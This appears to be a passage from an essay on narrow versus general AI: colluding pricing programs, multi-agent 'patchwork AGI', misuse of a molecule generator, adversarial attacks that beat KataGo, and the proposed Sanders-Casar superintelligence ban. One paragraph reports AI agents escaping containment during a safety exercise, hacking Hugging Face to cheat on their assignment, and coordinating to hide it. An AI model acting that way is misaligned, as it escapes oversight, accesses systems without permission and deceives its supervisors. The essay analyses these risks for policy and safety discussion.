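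The theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold for a whole society, and it shows only that the information is somewhere in the system. The collection may still be safe if no part can gather that information into a single plan. With a human coordinator, some of the model may exist only in that person's head. An automated coordinator could get any piece of the model by querying the services, so the queries it is allowed to make matter as much as the information each service holds.

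### Harmless parts, harmful combinations

Narrow systems can also interact badly without any coordinator. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that a textbook about flies was on sale at Amazon for over $23 million. Two sellers were using pricing programs, one setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's and the other at 1.270589 times the first's. Either rule would have been reasonable against a human competitor, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round, which would take a $100 book to $23 million in about 52 rounds.

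Pricing programs can learn to collude with almost no knowledge of the world. In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which simple learning programs set prices. The programs could not communicate, and in the main experiments they remembered only the previous round's prices. They consistently learned to charge more than firms would under competition. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

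Drexler argued that collusion among question-answering systems is "fragile and easily disrupted". A developer who controls all the systems can train them differently and assign them different roles, or have them check one another. This is good advice for a laboratory, but nobody has that control in an open market, and the owners of the pricing programs benefit from the high prices.

Agents that can exchange messages have more ways to coordinate. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, and they tried to hide their cheating and coordination. They were not narrow systems, so the incident is better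 evidence about the risks of large groups than about the risks of specialised tools.

A group of agents may also have abilities that none of its members has. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind called this possibility "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). To produce a financial report, for instance, one agent could divide up the work, a second could find company filings, a third could extract the figures and a fourth could run the calculations. Adding agents with different skills would extend the group's range of tasks until the group was general.

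A regulator who tested these agents individually would find four limited tools. Tomašev and colleagues therefore proposed also governing the connections between agents. They want agents to trade services in controlled markets, with auditable records, reputations that agents can lose, and barriers between the market and the outside world. That would make it easier to see what a group of agents can do, although someone would still have to decide what level of capability is too high.

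### Misuse of specialised tools

Drexler suggested that the problem of what AI systems might choose to do is relatively tractable, which leaves the question of how people will use them. He warned that AI services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous general agents.

Scientific tools are the clearest example. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes an experiment at a small drug-discovery company. The company's software normally searched for useful molecules and avoided toxic ones. When the researchers had it search for toxic ones instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and designing a molecule is only one step towards a weapon, but software that dealt with little except molecules had completed that step quickly.

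Narrow knowledge can make this problem worse. A general chatbot can sometimes recognise a suspicious request and refuse it, but a molecule generator has no information about people or their intentions, so it will process a poisoner's request the same way as a chemist's. Its developer must rely on outside safeguards, such as checking who uses the tool and recording their requests.

### Superhuman play with a blind spot

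A narrow system can also fail badly at its own task. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games when KataGo played at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring around a few of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo usually doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

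KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from such attacks. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, winning 91% of their games against the version KataGo's developers had retrained. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

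These failures are discouraging because Go should be an easy case. The rules never change, the whole board is visible, and the programs train by playing against an opponent. The attacks show that a narrow task and superhuman average performance aren't enough to make a system reliable against someone looking for its weak points. General models have exploitable weaknesses too, so the attacks aren't evidence that breadth would help.

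A second system may not catch the first one's mistakes. If two systems each miss one problem in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one problem in 10,000. But if they share a blind spot, the second won't catch the problems the first misses there. Pelrine also used the ring to beat Leela Zero, which other developers had built separately.

### Testing and certification

Safety engineers still have good reason to prefer systems with one job, because such systems are easier to specify and test. Drexler made the same point about products built for specific purposes by a separate development process. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, typically for a specific job such as flagging possible strokes on scans.

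Engineers can sometimes do better than testing when a system is very small. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues examined a prototype that tells drones how to avoid collisions, made up of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network took five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scored five possible instructions.

The researchers used a mathematical solver to check statements about how the networks should respond across whole ranges of inputs. Most held for every input in the range, which no number of test flights could establish. One failed, and the solver found an input that violated it. Such statements would be hard even to write for a general assistant, because the input can be any text and the right answer depends on what the user wants.

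When proof is impractical, the formula for checking a single rule gives the number of tests needed. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Testing 1,000 tasks this way takes about 30 million tests, whether one general system performs all the tasks or 1,000 narrow systems perform one each.

The difference is in how much retesting an update requires. After updating one narrow system, the engineer has to repeat 30,000 tests. An update to the general system could affect any task, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed, so the engineer may have to repeat all 30 million. This is a strong practical argument for specialisation, whatever the systems know.

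This argument requires the tests to resemble the cases the system will meet in use, and the tests count for little against an attacker, as KataGo's record shows. Certifying each system separately also doesn't certify the collection. If each of 20 connected services can work normally, give poor answers or fail completely, the collection has about 3.5 billion possible states. Engineers can reduce that number by limiting which services may exchange data, but this also limits what the collection can achieve.

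### Permitting narrow AI and restricting general AI

Some proposals would write the distinction between narrow and general AI into law. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the most dangerous systems are those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes rules that become stricter as a system combines more of these properties. Developers of systems with all three would be strictly liable for harm, even if nobody had been careless. Powerful tools that lack at least one of the properties would remain available.

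Aguirre also proposed limiting computing to 10^27 arithmetic operations for training a model and 10^20 per second for running it. Officials can measure computing more easily than generality, and few narrow systems would come near these limits. But a limit on each model doesn't restrict a collection. A thousand systems trained with 10^25 operations each would individually be at 1% of the training limit, but together they would have used ten times the limit. They might exceed the limit on running speed if regulators counted all the connected services as one system.

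In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a much broader ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban both kinds and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

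The first definition depends on breadth, so it would not cover a chess engine or a mammogram reader. The words about easy modification matter for specialised language models, because a little retraining can often restore the abilities of the general model they came from. If the original model were illegal, the specialised version probably would be too, which would rule out the cheapest way to make specialised systems.

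A second part of the bill depends less on how broad a system is. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article by a critic of the bill. The bill defines these as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Read literally, several of them could apply to narrow tools.

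| Precursor characteristic | Narrow tool that might have it |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | A program that searches for better network designs |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A molecule generator |
| Deceiving humans | A poker program that bluffs |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | An automated security tester |
| Modifying its own functions | A spam filter that retrains itself |

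Courts or regulators might interpret the list more narrowly, because bluffing at poker is unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But the sponsors' summary lists no exemption for narrow systems, so the legality of these systems seems to depend on how officials read the definitions. An explicit exemption for tools with a defined task and limited actions would make the sponsors' intention clearer, although it would have to exclude tools like the molecule generator.

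The first characteristic on the list would also prevent much of what Drexler proposed. His collection can take on new tasks because some of its services automate AI development. Without those services, people would have to build each new narrow system themselves, and the rare tasks would again be too expensive to cover.

### Competition, enforcement and lost benefits

Critics of the ban worry that other countries would go ahead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory US pause without an international agreement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a pause might be necessary, even for several years, but that a permanent, unilateral ban went too far. He also wants a federal AI agency, so he isn't defending the present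 system.

The sponsors propose to stop others from building superintelligence through international agreements and export controls. Whether that would work depends mainly on China. Under a ban, a country that kept its narrow systems would become only slightly less competitive in weather forecasting, where they still lead, but much less competitive in software, where general models are ahead.

Enforcement would be difficult because generality has no agreed measure. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models that companies already use, since its sponsors said in September that today's models can automate AI research and hack into computers. The criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A ban on possession would be hard to enforce for models people have already downloaded. Limits on computing are easier to check, at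 least for large data centres, but they will become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, objected that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific advances, higher productivity and lower costs for families. How much society would lose depends on how well narrow systems could replace general ones. As a rough illustration, the invented company with 1,000 tasks would pay about $124 million to use a rented general model for its 900 rarer tasks. Building a specialised system for each of those tasks would cost about $452 million, so the company would more likely leave many of them undone. Automated development could reduce the difference in cost, but the proposed legislation would restrict that too.

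In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. Such a law could ban the services that Drexler relied on to make a collection of narrow systems comprehensive, while leaving general assistants legal.
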